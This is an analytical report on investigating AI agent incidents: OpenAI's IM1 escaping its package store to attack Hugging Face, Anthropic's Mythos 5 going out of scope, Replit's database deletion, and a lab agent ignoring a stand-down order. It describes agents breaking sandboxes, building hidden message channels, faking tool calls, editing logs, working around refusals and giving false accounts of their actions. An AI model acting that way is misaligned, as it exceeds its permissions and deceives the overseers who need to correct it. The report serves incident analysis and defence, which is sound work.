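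### How access in training can become a trait

These differences may come from the models' training. OpenAI trained IM1 during the weeks when agents could use the package store to reach a message board and the internet, neither of which OpenAI had meant to provide. IM1 was therefore learning in an environment where it could do more than its developers knew.

Much of that training was reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever a model did before earning a reward. A simplified calculation shows how a rare break-in can become the model's usual approach. Suppose honest attempts at a task earn the reward 20% of the time, breaking into a neighbouring system earns it 80% of the time, and the model starts by trying the break-in in 1% of its attempts. If each round of training scales the use of each approach in proportion to its success rate, the ratio of break-ins to honest attempts quadruples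 every round. Break-ins go from 1% of attempts to about 4%, 14%, 39% and, after four rounds, 72%. Real training is slower and messier, but the same shift needs only an occasional early success and a reward that ignores how the model got the answer.

OpenAI found cases like this when it reviewed its training records. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could query but not see. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the original into its answer and received the reward. Cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs that contributed to IM1. So did infrastructure probing, which OpenAI found in one of those runs.

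The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level during one run, but more serious ones, such as those passing on data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of legitimate exercises with a collaboration tool, in which working with other agents helped agents succeed.

The model seems to have learned a general tendency more than a particular method. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store in early July, it removed the shared login, which should have stopped an agent that had only memorised the old method. But agents soon built a new board out of folder names. Some seemed surprised to find it. "We've found other agents!" one wrote, in reasoning that METR quotes. This suggests the agent was disposed to use such a channel but didn't expect to find one.

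Training can blur the line between the model and its access. Suppose the retailer's vendor had trained the new model on practice systems where it could find master passwords, and had rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of how it got in. The model would already have a habit of looking for passwords when the retailer started using it. An engineer who swapped in the old model would see the deletions stop and correctly blame the new one, but the cause of its behaviour would be access that somebody at another company had left open months earlier. Removing the passwords from the practice systems afterwards would protect later models, but this one would keep the habit.

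OpenAI's evidence for this account is suggestive but has no control. To show that the open package store changed IM1, OpenAI would have to train the same model with the store closed and compare the two. Without that comparison, other explanations remain possible. For example, a rise in probing can reflect growing skill as well as growing willingness, because a model that gets better at finding flaws during training will succeed at probing more often and may do more of it as a result.

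### A model trained to exploit flawed tests

Anthropic ran a comparison that comes closer to a controlled experiment. It trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on exercises that encouraged reward hacking, then put the variant through the simulated Hugging Face scenario. In this scenario, the agent gets a hacking task that it can't complete honestly and a warning that exploiting an unrelated flaw doesn't count. The agent can get the answer only by going through a simulated package store to the simulated Hugging Face and into a private dataset. A message board in the store has notes from other agents on how to do this.

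The variant attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 and the other seven released models never did. The error bar on Anthropic's chart runs from about 26% to 52%, which is what 19 attacks in 50 runs would give. If the ordinary Opus 4.8 also had 50 runs, its true attack rate could be as high as about 6%, but chance can't explain the difference between it and the variant.

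The two models have a common origin and had the same tools, notes and task. The break-ins were easy, so any extra hacking skill the variant had picked up would have mattered little. This is the best evidence in these cases that training can change a model's propensity to attack outsiders while its access stays the same.

The experiment shows that reward hacking can produce this kind of attack, but not that it caused the real one. Anthropic deliberately trained the variant to exploit flawed exercises, probably much more intensively than a developer would by accident. IM1 is also a different company's model with a different training history. OpenAI's records show that IM1's training included some of the same elements, but how much they contributed to the attack is still unknown.

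Mythos 5's result was zero in the Hugging Face scenario, but it did severe harm in 82% of capture-the-flag runs, where the task was also impossible to complete within the rules. One difference is that the Hugging Face scenario included an explicit rule that an unrelated exploit would not count. That rule may have been enough to stop Mythos 5 but not the variant, although the scenarios differ in too many other ways to be sure. A company that had tested Mythos 5 only on the Hugging Face scenario would have thought it was safe.

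### Anthropic's search for the source

Anthropic searched its own training, focusing on biased reasoning, and found no single root cause. In 12 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on the 10-point scale, where higher is worse, while Opus 5 averaged about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

But Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 to 4.7, and several older models scored higher. If biased reasoning were the whole explanation, Opus 4.7 should have done at least as much harm as Mythos 5 in the capture-the-flag scenario, but it did about a quarter as much. The two models must differ in some other way. Mythos 5 may be more willing to act on a convenient conclusion, or better able to carry out the harmful plan.

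The training records don't give a simple answer either. Anthropic used a model to flag milder cases, in which an agent recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. The most common excuse was that the tests wouldn't check. Flagged cases fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. In Mythos 5.1, the better-behaved model, they stayed at about 2.5%, slightly above Mythos 5's late rate.

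Anthropic also searched for reckless or dishonest acts that a model excused on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, as Mythos 5 did during its incident. In one set of computer-use exercises, these occurred in about 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training, far more than in any other model Anthropic checked. Some exercises were faulty and had no proper solution, so the agents invented data, guessed passwords or got around logins. By the end of training, the rate had fallen to about 0.14%, below Opus 5's 0.21%, although Opus 5 behaved much better in most of the later tests.

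These findings look like the reverse of OpenAI's, where the bad behaviour rose during training. Both may be right, because OpenAI counted the probing of infrastructure and Anthropic counted excuses, and a model could learn to probe more while making fewer excuses. Anthropic's exercises may have taught a belief as well as a habit. Many of them are simulations, and the company suspects that its models may have learned to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That assumption was correct in the computer-use exercises but wrong in Mythos 5's incident.

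The clearest lead is that Anthropic released a version of Mythos 5 trained without the early exercises in respecting boundaries. Comparing it with the version that had them doesn't isolate the exercises' effect, because Anthropic had also begun to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions might be less likely to check whether a target is in scope.

The later experiment, which continued training from a midway copy of the model, provides stronger evidence. The copy initially scored about 5.2 for biased reasoning. Ordinary training reduced that by about 1.1 points, and the wider set of boundary exercises seems to have removed roughly another 1.3. This shows that the company could have reduced the bias before release, though it can't show where the bias came from.

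A similar experiment on IM1 could test whether the open package store affected its behavior. OpenAI would have to take a copy of the model from before the agents found the message board and continue training it with the store closed. But OpenAI has since shut IM1 down and moved the saved copies into restricted storage. METR could not question the model during its investigation, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

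## What records does an investigator need when the run cannot be repeated?

OpenAI shut IM1 down soon after the Hugging Face attack, so outside investigators couldn't replay its runs. A company that rents its model can just as easily lose the ability to replay a run. By the time the retailer's engineers start work, the vendor may have withdrawn the old model, and staff will have restored the database and narrowed the account's permissions. The engineers then have only what their systems recorded during the incident.

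An investigator needs records of what the agent had read, what it could reach and what had recently changed, as well as the harmful action itself, because the same action can have different causes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the system faster, or it may have meant to escape oversight. The logged command could be the same in either case.

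### Which records bear on which causes

Ezell and colleagues borrow their approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake. Their *system factors* are the training, system prompt and scaffold, which stay the same between uses. *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information the agent receives. *Cognitive errors*, the last link in the chain, are visible flaws in what the agent does.

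The framework has four kinds of cognitive error, and any of them could have caused the deletion at the retailer. The agent may have overlooked a note that the orders database was in use (observation). It may have read the note and misunderstood it (understanding), or understood it and deleted the database anyway (decision-making). Or it may have chosen the right files but written a command that matched too many (action execution). A bad decision is the most likely of the four to reflect propensity, while the others look more like weak competence.

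Each type of record helps with only some of these questions:

| Record | Factors it bears on |
|---|---|
| User prompts, web pages and other outside information | Contextual |
| Tool versions, access requirements, errors and stored data | Contextual |
| Logs of the scaffold's components, change logs | System |
| The model's reasoning, outputs and actions, with timestamps | All three |

Ezell and colleagues want a separate log for each component, because what a user typed may not be what the model received. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a case where the two differed. A researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but it began deleting messages in bulk because its memory system had dropped the instruction. An investigator who saw only her chat history might conclude that the model had ignored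 a clear instruction. A log of the text the model received would show that the instruction was missing, which points to the scaffold.

Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, and not at all for some approved customers. They suggest keeping logs longer for agents with riskier tools or tasks, even before anything goes wrong. They also want developers to record how the agent got access to each tool, for example through a user's login, the developer's login, or an account the agent created.

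### What the agent could do and what it did

*Beyond Predictable Paths*, a September 2026 proposal by Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. It mainly concerns incidents in which someone attacks an agent, but Pustozerova and colleagues think the same description of the agent could also be used for cases like OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Under the proposal, a report should list both the tools the agent had and the tools it used, and both the autonomy its designers allowed and the autonomy it exercised. What an agent is allowed to do can differ widely from what it does, just as Android apps often request permissions they never use. The report should include the retailer's master password, even though the agent didn't use it in this deletion, because it could let the agent cause another.

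Pustozerova and colleagues also want a report to identify who first gave the task, which agents passed it on, and whose identity and login each agent used. They would record everything the agent read from memory or wrote to it, in a form where any alteration can be detected. They distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the part it publishes, since full logs can expose personal data and trade secrets. The list is based on expert opinion, and they leave open which items should be compulsory.

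The two proposals together give a checklist short enough to complete on the day of an incident. The retailer's might look like this:

| Item | Entry for Tuesday night | Last changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New model, with exact version and settings | Monday of the previous week |
| Scaffold | Version installed in spring | Spring |
| Permissions granted | Full control of the database | Wednesday |
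| Permissions used | Read, archive, delete | First deletion on Tuesday night |
| Source of each credential | Account login from the administrator; master password in a settings file, unused | Two years ago |
| Prompts | System prompt and clean-up request, as they reached the model | Spring |
| Safeguards | No approval step for deletions | Never in place |
| Token budget | Twice the old limit | Monday of the previous week |

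The dates narrow the search. The settings file and the missing approval step may be dangerous, but neither explains why the deletion happened this week and not last year. The table also shows that someone doubled the token budget on the day the new model arrived, which neither side mentioned. The dates should come from the systems themselves, because the people who made the changes may misremember the dates or have a reason to leave out a change.

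### Comparisons that happen by themselves

When the records date each change to the model and its permissions, an investigator can look for a *natural experiment*, a comparison created by ordinary events rather than by a researcher. If a company upgrades the model and leaves permissions alone, the change in the incident rate is evidence about the model. Widening permissions while keeping the same model gives evidence about access.

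The retailer had a small natural experiment of the first kind. For two nights, the new model ran with the old, narrow account, and there was no incident. But if the model causes an incident on 0.5% of such nights, as in the earlier invented table, two nights would pass without one 99% of the time.

A larger operator can learn more. Suppose a company runs the same clean-up agent for hundreds of shops, all on the old model. On 1 March, some of the shops widen the agent's access. These are the incidents per 10,000 runs:

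| | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops that widened access | 20 | 150 | +130 |
| Shops that did not | 10 | 40 | +30 |

Incidents also rose in the shops that changed nothing, perhaps because a spring sale left messier records. A method called *difference-in-differences* subtracts that background rise from the rise in the other shops:

(150 − 20) − (40 − 10) = 100

So wider access added an estimated 100 incidents per 10,000 runs, or one percentage point. If each figure comes from 10,000 independent runs, the range around that estimate from chance alone is roughly 71 to 129.

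The estimate assumes that, without wider access, incidents in the first group would also have risen by 30. This assumption is called *parallel trends*. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the investigator can check whether incidents in the two groups moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven. It would fail if administrators widened access because their records were already getting messier.

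The assumption also depends on whether the rise is measured as a difference or a ratio. Incidents in the unchanged shops rose by 30, which was a fourfold increase. If incidents in the other shops would also have quadrupled without wider access, they would have reached 80, leaving only 70 to attribute to access.

The two groups must differ only in the change being tested, and one group's agents must not affect the other's. AISI's agents broke the second condition by leaving accounts on GitHub for later agents to find. Both groups must also use the same count, whether it covers all attempts or only completed deletions.

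Model upgrades are harder to study this way. If a vendor moves every customer on the same day, there is no comparison group, as there would be with a gradual release. An upgrade may also contain several changes. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI wrote that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator could use customers' logs to show that the update mattered, but only OpenAI's change log could help identify which of the changes were responsible.

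### Putting the experiment into the logs

Ordinary logs can be misleading because people choose when to intervene. If the retailer's staff review only the riskiest commands, those commands may go wrong more often than the others, which would make review look harmful. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) removes this problem by choosing at random when to intervene.

Each time an agent reaches a certain kind of decision, such as a proposed tool call, their software records everything that has happened so far and in effect tosses a coin. On heads, a stronger model reviews the call. On tails, the call goes ahead. The agent then carries on, and the software tosses again at the next such decision. The effect of review at a decision with history *h* is

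average outcome after *h* with review − average outcome after *h* without review

Long histories rarely repeat exactly, so the researchers average over groups of similar decisions, such as all proposed order cancellations. Because they know the coin's odds, they can estimate the average effect without a correct model of how the agent behaves. They also estimate what would happen if nobody reviewed any later call, or if staff always reviewed one kind of call, but these estimates require further assumptions about how the effect varies with the history.

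Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. In a simulated shop, they ran a customer-service agent based on GPT-5 nano 2,280 times and estimated that reviewing a call made success more likely, whether the call read data or changed it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, review had almost no effect overall on calls that read data, but it helped when the agent looked up account details. They then tested nine review policies directly, with 456 runs each, and for eight of them the measured gain fell within the range the method had predicted.

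The second benchmark simulates a phone. Reviewing one of GPT-5 nano's tool calls about time or calculations, while later calls were still reviewed at random, raised its score by an average of 1.8 points, which is compatible with no effect. The average gain was 6.9 points when the call was to the tool that builds timestamps.

The third experiment is closest to an incident. It used ImpossibleBench, whose contradictory tests can lead a model to cheat. After a failed attempt, a Qwen3.5 Flash agent randomly received either a neutral note or a message encouraging forbidden edits to the tests. When at least 80% of the tests were passing, the encouragement raised rule-breaking by 5.7 percentage points. When fewer than half were passing, the effect was 0.3 points, which is compatible with no effect. The effect also looked larger with one attempt left (9.4 points) than after the first failure (3.3),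 but the margins of error overlap. At least with this model, an agent that has almost finished may therefore be more easily led to break the rules.

All the agents tested ran on fairly small models, and the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting their margins of error for how many they made. The method also assumes that runs don't influence each other, so it would not have suited the agents on OpenAI's message board. The method only works if the random choices were logged before the incident. The retailer shouldn't randomly skip reviews of deletions, but it could randomise extra checks on harmless commands such as archiving. After an incident, its logs would show how much a check at that kind of step usually helps.

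### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build a product on top of a database of business contacts. By Huang's account, he wrote his main restrictions in capital letters, and the agent performed well enough for eight days. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 records about executives, even though Lemkin had also ordered a *code freeze*, a period in which nothing should change.

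Huang's account and the company's public statements fill in only part of the checklist. The permissions let an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, delete data from the production database, which holds live data. Lemkin's prompts stated his restrictions explicitly. No safeguard outside the model blocked the deletion. Huang's account does not include the model version, the scaffold version, the token budget or the date when any of them last changed.

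That is enough to identify access as a but-for cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible", and Fortune (2025) reported that the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. If they had been separated before the incident, the same command would have missed the live data.

The model's contribution is less clear. If its version and permissions stayed the same for all nine days, its access made the deletion possible throughout, and something about the ninth day triggered it. That could have been the task, a long history of earlier work, or chance. If Replit updated the model or scaffold on the eighth day, the update could also have been a cause. An outsider can't choose between these explanations because the dates of any changes are missing.

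Replit was better placed to find out because it introduced the separation gradually. It could have compared users who got it early with users on the same model who were still waiting, counting losses of production data and destructive commands issued during a freeze. If the losses fell while the commands continued, the company would have fixed the agent's access but not its conduct. Replit also announced better recovery tools and a planning mode in which the agent can't change live code, so it would need the date each user received each change. According to NDTV, Masad promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened".

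### The agent's own account

After the deletion, Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data. Lemkin could test that claim, and it proved false when he recovered it. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also said it had "panicked instead of thinking". No log could confirm that explanation, which is the kind people give and which appears many times in a language model's training data.

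An incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory shows how easily such explanations change. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reports that the laboratory's main agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended installing a software tool. A second agent objected, the lead researcher agreed to wait, and the main agent acknowledged an order to stand down. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded the main agent an article about the tool for discussion, then said "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking. The agent replied "with your approval, I will proceed to install" and started at once. In about twelve minutes it installed 107 unauthorised components and overwrote a registry. It then tried a command that needed administrator rights, which the system refused.

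The agent first reported the event to the second agent, without being asked, as a technical failure in which "a necessary dependency is not installed". In a later structured interview, it said that it had breached policy and that the tool's benefits had seemed to cancel the order. The same model thus described the event as an unfinished job or as misconduct, depending on how the subject came up.

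Cuadros and Maiga base their timeline on command histories, messages and configuration files, and treat the interview as secondary. They recommend structured questions over spontaneous reports, which seems sensible, but the second account's contrition doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Models tend to agree with the people questioning them, so an interviewer who asks about a breach of policy may get a confession to one. An investigator can use either account to form hypotheses and check them against the logs. Here, the log of the refused command is good evidence that the agent was willing to go further than its permissions allowed.

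The logs also allow a comparison with the two weeks or so before the incident, when the agent had equivalent access and no similar event was recorded. Fourteen days without an incident are compatible with a daily risk as high as 19%, so they are weak evidence about how dangerous the access was. The article may have prompted the installation, or it may have revived an intention the agent already had. Cuadros and Maiga accept that one case can't show which, and they disclose that Cuadros both built the system and took part in the incident.

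Even an investigator with good logs can stop too early. The second agent found and removed one unauthorised package the next day, but missed the damaged registry and the 107 components. These went unnoticed until a later review examined the files themselves.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out the fullest outside investigation of an agent incident so far, at OpenAI. They expected to spend two days on site in late July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

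Besides reconstructing the attack, their report shows that in a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had at some point received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. A record of only the prompts OpenAI wrote would therefore leave out many of the instructions those agents were following.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way contains mostly attackers, so it can't show how they differed from other agents. The later set covered agents that had used the board, whether or not they joined the attack. METR tested the set's completeness by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had written each one. It concluded that these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Most of the tens of thousands of agents launched on the same benchmark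 were outside the set, so it can't show what share of all agents would have joined the attack.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times and no time for each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the sequence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. Agents also changed some of the action logs they could reach, but Redwood Research's Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary of the investigation that the transcripts didn't come from those logs. OpenAI's evidence survived partly because agents had failed to reach the original copy, which supports the advice to keep logs where an agent can't write to them.

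GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the transcript reading and had itself taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had misleadingly described a malicious code change. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but doubts it would have caught a lie. Having a different developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

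OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on topics such as the models involved, the sequence of events and the agents' reasoning. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that it considered how its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

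Within those limits, the investigation is strong evidence about what the agents did and what reasons they gave. It can't show how much the model and its set-up each contributed to the incident. To find that out, the investigators would have had to run IM1 with one thing changed, which was impossible once OpenAI had shut it down.

METR had asked for much more before it began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also test what happens when the developer removes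 parts of that data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner.

Locking the model away from everyone removed the best evidence about its propensities. OpenAI had an understandable reason to restrict a model that had just attacked another company, but it could have kept a copy for supervised tests on an isolated machine.

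### Incident counts need a denominator

The Decoder also reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These incidents show that such conduct occurs at several developers, but estimating how often would also require the total number of runs.

Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If a company records 10 incidents in a million runs one year and 30 in six million the next, its incident rate has halved even though the number of incidents has tripled.

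Public databases are also limited by what people report. According to TIME, the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories, had passed its 2024 total by October 2025, partly because media attention had grown. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, compares such data with the reports that California requires from operators of self-driving cars. It uses each source to classify the problem into phases modelled on the stages of an epidemic. Agreement between the two sources was 0.062, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

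Even a correct overall rate can blame the wrong cause. Suppose two models behave identically, with incidents in 0.1% of runs with narrow access and 2% of runs with wide access. Customers trust the newer model more, so they give it wide access more often:

| | Narrow-access runs | Wide-access runs | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90,000 | 10,000 | 290 |
| New model | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1,810 |

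Each model has 100,000 runs, and the new one appears six times as dangerous even though there is no difference between them. Investigators can avoid this mistake by counting incidents and runs separately for each model at each level of access. They can't get those totals from news reports, so they have to get them from the companies that run the agents.

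## Which remedy follows from which finding?

A company that knows why its agent did harm still has to decide what to change. The cause narrows the choice, and it also determines how to test whether a fix has worked:

| Finding | Remedies | Test of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | Evaluate the model again, limit who can use it, strengthen likely targets | The new model fails against the strengthened target |
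| Excess access | Remove permissions, restrict the network, isolate the agent | The same model can't reach the target even when told to try |
| Propensity | Retrain or withdraw the model | The model attempts less harm with the same access |
| Strong interaction | Review every permission when the model changes | Someone has approved each permission for the current model |

Suppose replays show that the retailer's old model couldn't use the master password in the settings file and the new one can. Any permission that was safe only because the old model was weak may no longer be safe, so the engineers need to test the new model against everything else it can reach. The vendor can also limit who uses the model. OpenAI did this with Astra, a model with strong hacking skills that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would start with a small group of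 organisations and give access to more once it was confident that Astra would help defenders with less risk of misuse.

Such limits protect only temporarily, because OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Likely targets therefore need stronger defences too. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build such defences.

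The usual remedy for excess access is *least privilege*, which means giving each account only the access its task requires. The retailer's agent needs to read and archive records, so its account shouldn't be able to delete a database. Network access is harder to limit because some routes are indirect, like the one through OpenAI's package store. Engineers therefore have to list every service the agent can reach, and then everything those services can reach. Anthropic now also asks outside testers to have the model itself try to break out, under close supervision and with no internet connection, before an evaluation begins.

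If the finding is propensity, the remedy is to retrain the model or withdraw it. The retailer can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can switch to another one. Retraining may also have side effects, or developers may fear it does. Anthropic's employees found the version of Mythos 5 without the early boundary exercises much more usable, but Anthropic no longer believes the exercises were particularly responsible for the model's laziness.

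A better-aligned model can still do more harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far and also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 2% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, so it does harm in 0.2% of runs. If its successor attempts harm in only 1% of runs but succeeds in 40% of those attempts, it does harm in 0.4% of runs.

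With a strong interaction between model and access, the danger comes from giving a new model permissions that someone approved for an older one. That happened at AISI, which admitted that it had been too slow to revisit its judgement on internet access as models improved. A change of model therefore has to trigger a review. A rule that required one only when permissions changed would have missed the problem, because open access was already standard in AISI's hacking tests. For each permission, the retailer could record which model an engineer last approved it for, and treat all those approvals as expired when a new model arrives. If the list is long, the engineers can begin with permissions whose misuse they couldn't undo.

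### The cheapest fix may not act on the largest cause

Suppose the retailer has another agent, which compiles sales reports and has had an open internet connection for two years. In March, the retailer gives it a new model, and the number of runs in which it uploads customer data to an outside website rises from 1 to 30 per 10,000. Nothing else changed, so a before-and-after comparison attributes the whole rise to the model. The agent runs 10,000 times a month and each leak costs $5,000, so the leaks cost $150,000 a month. The engineers test three fixes:

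| Fix | Leaks prevented per month | Monthly cost of the fix | Net monthly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to the old model | 29 | $40,000 | $105,000 |
| Have staff approve every upload | 24 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Allow connections only to the few sites the agent needs | 27 | $2,000 | $133,000 |

Restricting the network is the best first step, even though the connection did not change. A leak needs both the model's conduct and a route out, and the route is much cheaper to remove. Three leaks a month would remain. Going back to the old model as well could prevent at most those three, so it would be worth $40,000 only if each leak cost more than about $13,300.

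The downside of closing a route depends on what people use it for. Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises weren't meant to have internet access, so isolating them properly would have had little downside. Cutting off AISI's agents completely would make the tests less realistic, so AISI is building finer network controls instead.

### Restrictions can lose force as models improve

The retailer's network rule stops 90% of the leaks because this model seldom finds a way around it. A more capable model might do so more often. If the next two models attempted just as many uploads but the rule stopped only 70% and then 30% of them, leaks would rise from 3 a month to 9 and then 21. Nine leaks would cost $45,000 a month, so paying $40,000 a month for a model that didn't attempt the uploads would already be worthwhile.

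OpenAI's restrictions failed much sooner. After rebuilding the package store, OpenAI recorded three early failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. About 35 hours later, an agent reached the internet. The repairs had not changed the agents' skills or habits.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the attack, thinks this will keep happening. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents "are going to be much more capable in six months". Her warning applies to agents with the same motivations as those in the attack, so it supports changing what models try to do as well as what they can reach.

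Several independent barriers are much stronger than one, but they can all weaken at once. If three barriers each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If a better model means each barrier stops only 70%, 27 in 1,000 get through. Barriers that rely on the same service, such as OpenAI's package store, aren't independent.

How well a block works also depends on how the model responds to it. Anthropic tested the classifier from "auto mode", a feature of its coding product that refuses dangerous actions, on the records of three incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action to get around it. Anthropic still expects that the classifier would have stopped Mythos 5, whose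 workarounds were simple, but a more inventive model with the same persistence would be harder to stop.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI changed

The three organisations announced these measures in August and September:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stronger isolation, fewer shared services and outside connections | No internet by default in hacking tests, with a check before each one | Internet access needs a justification |
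| Monitoring | Monitors read models' reasoning; staff must pause a run if they can't rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes | A classifier blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Model and training | IM1 locked away; two-week training pause; largest run on hold; training to stop safely | Riskier training exercises paused for several weeks; more boundary training | None, apart from cutting off internal access to the most capable models during the incident |
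| Tasks and instructions | Rewards for identifying broken tasks | Solvable tasks and explicit limits | Checks that tasks are solvable as intended |

AISI and the two developers all restricted access and added live monitoring, which fits their findings that open routes and unwatched runs contributed to the incidents. The developers also changed their training, which implies that they consider the models' conduct part of the cause. AISI doesn't train models, so we can't infer from the lack of a training change whether it blamed Mythos 5.

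One of Anthropic's changes addresses a specific cause, the false statement in its prompts that there was no internet access. Testers must now phrase a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left a connection open.

OpenAI's measures are weaker evidence of what caused the attack, because the attack was not its only reason for adopting them. Early evidence had also suggested that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The strictest security rules now cover all work with Astra and all hacking-related work. The rule for Astra is a remedy for capability, since OpenAI based it on what the model can do. OpenAI's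 *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Closing the route an agent used won't fix a faulty model, which may also be in use elsewhere, and replacing the model leaves an open route that later models can use.

If a company wrongly blames access, it closes its own access route, but the model continues the same behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had found its Mythos 5 incident by 24 July, and Mythos 5 agents went out of scope in AISI's test between 25 and 28 July. Sealing the environments that Anthropic's partner had built could not have prevented the behaviour in AISI's test, because AISI had provided its own connection.

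If a company wrongly blames the model, the route stays open to the next one. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, all in environments from the same partner. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 got out by the same path the research model used. If Anthropic had noticed at the time and only withdrawn that version, the path would have stayed open.

Suppose the retailer's vendor has 200 customers, 40 of whom have left a master password where the agent can read it. If the vendor blames the deletion on one careless administrator, the other 39 customers are still at risk. If the retailer blames the model and replaces it but leaves the password in place, then with two upgrades a year, six more models will have access to it over the next three years.

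Closing the route first makes sense while the cause is uncertain, because it is often quick and easy to reverse. But it also prevents the incidents that would have drawn attention to a bad habit in the model, so someone has to keep counting the attempts the new restriction blocks and report that count to the vendor.

### Who gains from each explanation

A developer has good reason to prefer almost any explanation to propensity, because a bad habit can affect every product that uses the model, while blaming access limits the problem to one test. A capability explanation can even serve as advertising, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. But OpenAI and Anthropic both later published evidence of bad habits in their own models, which fits poorly with that suspicion.

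Commercial rivalry can also affect how companies describe their remedies. When OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training exercises for several weeks.

When a vendor's agent causes damage, the company that deployed it gains from blaming the model, because the vendor may then have to pay, while the vendor gains from blaming the permissions the company gave the agent. If only one of them holds the logs, the other should be wary of any explanation that comes without those logs.

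Evaluators have mixed motives. A dangerous model makes AISI's work look more important, but a poorly supervised test makes AISI look careless, and AISI acknowledged both problems in its report. METR depends on developers for access. It took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but a commenter on METR's LessWrong post of the report argued that the investigation shouldn't be called independent when OpenAI could redact parts of the report. The investigation also didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies, so it provides no outside check on whether they fit the cause.

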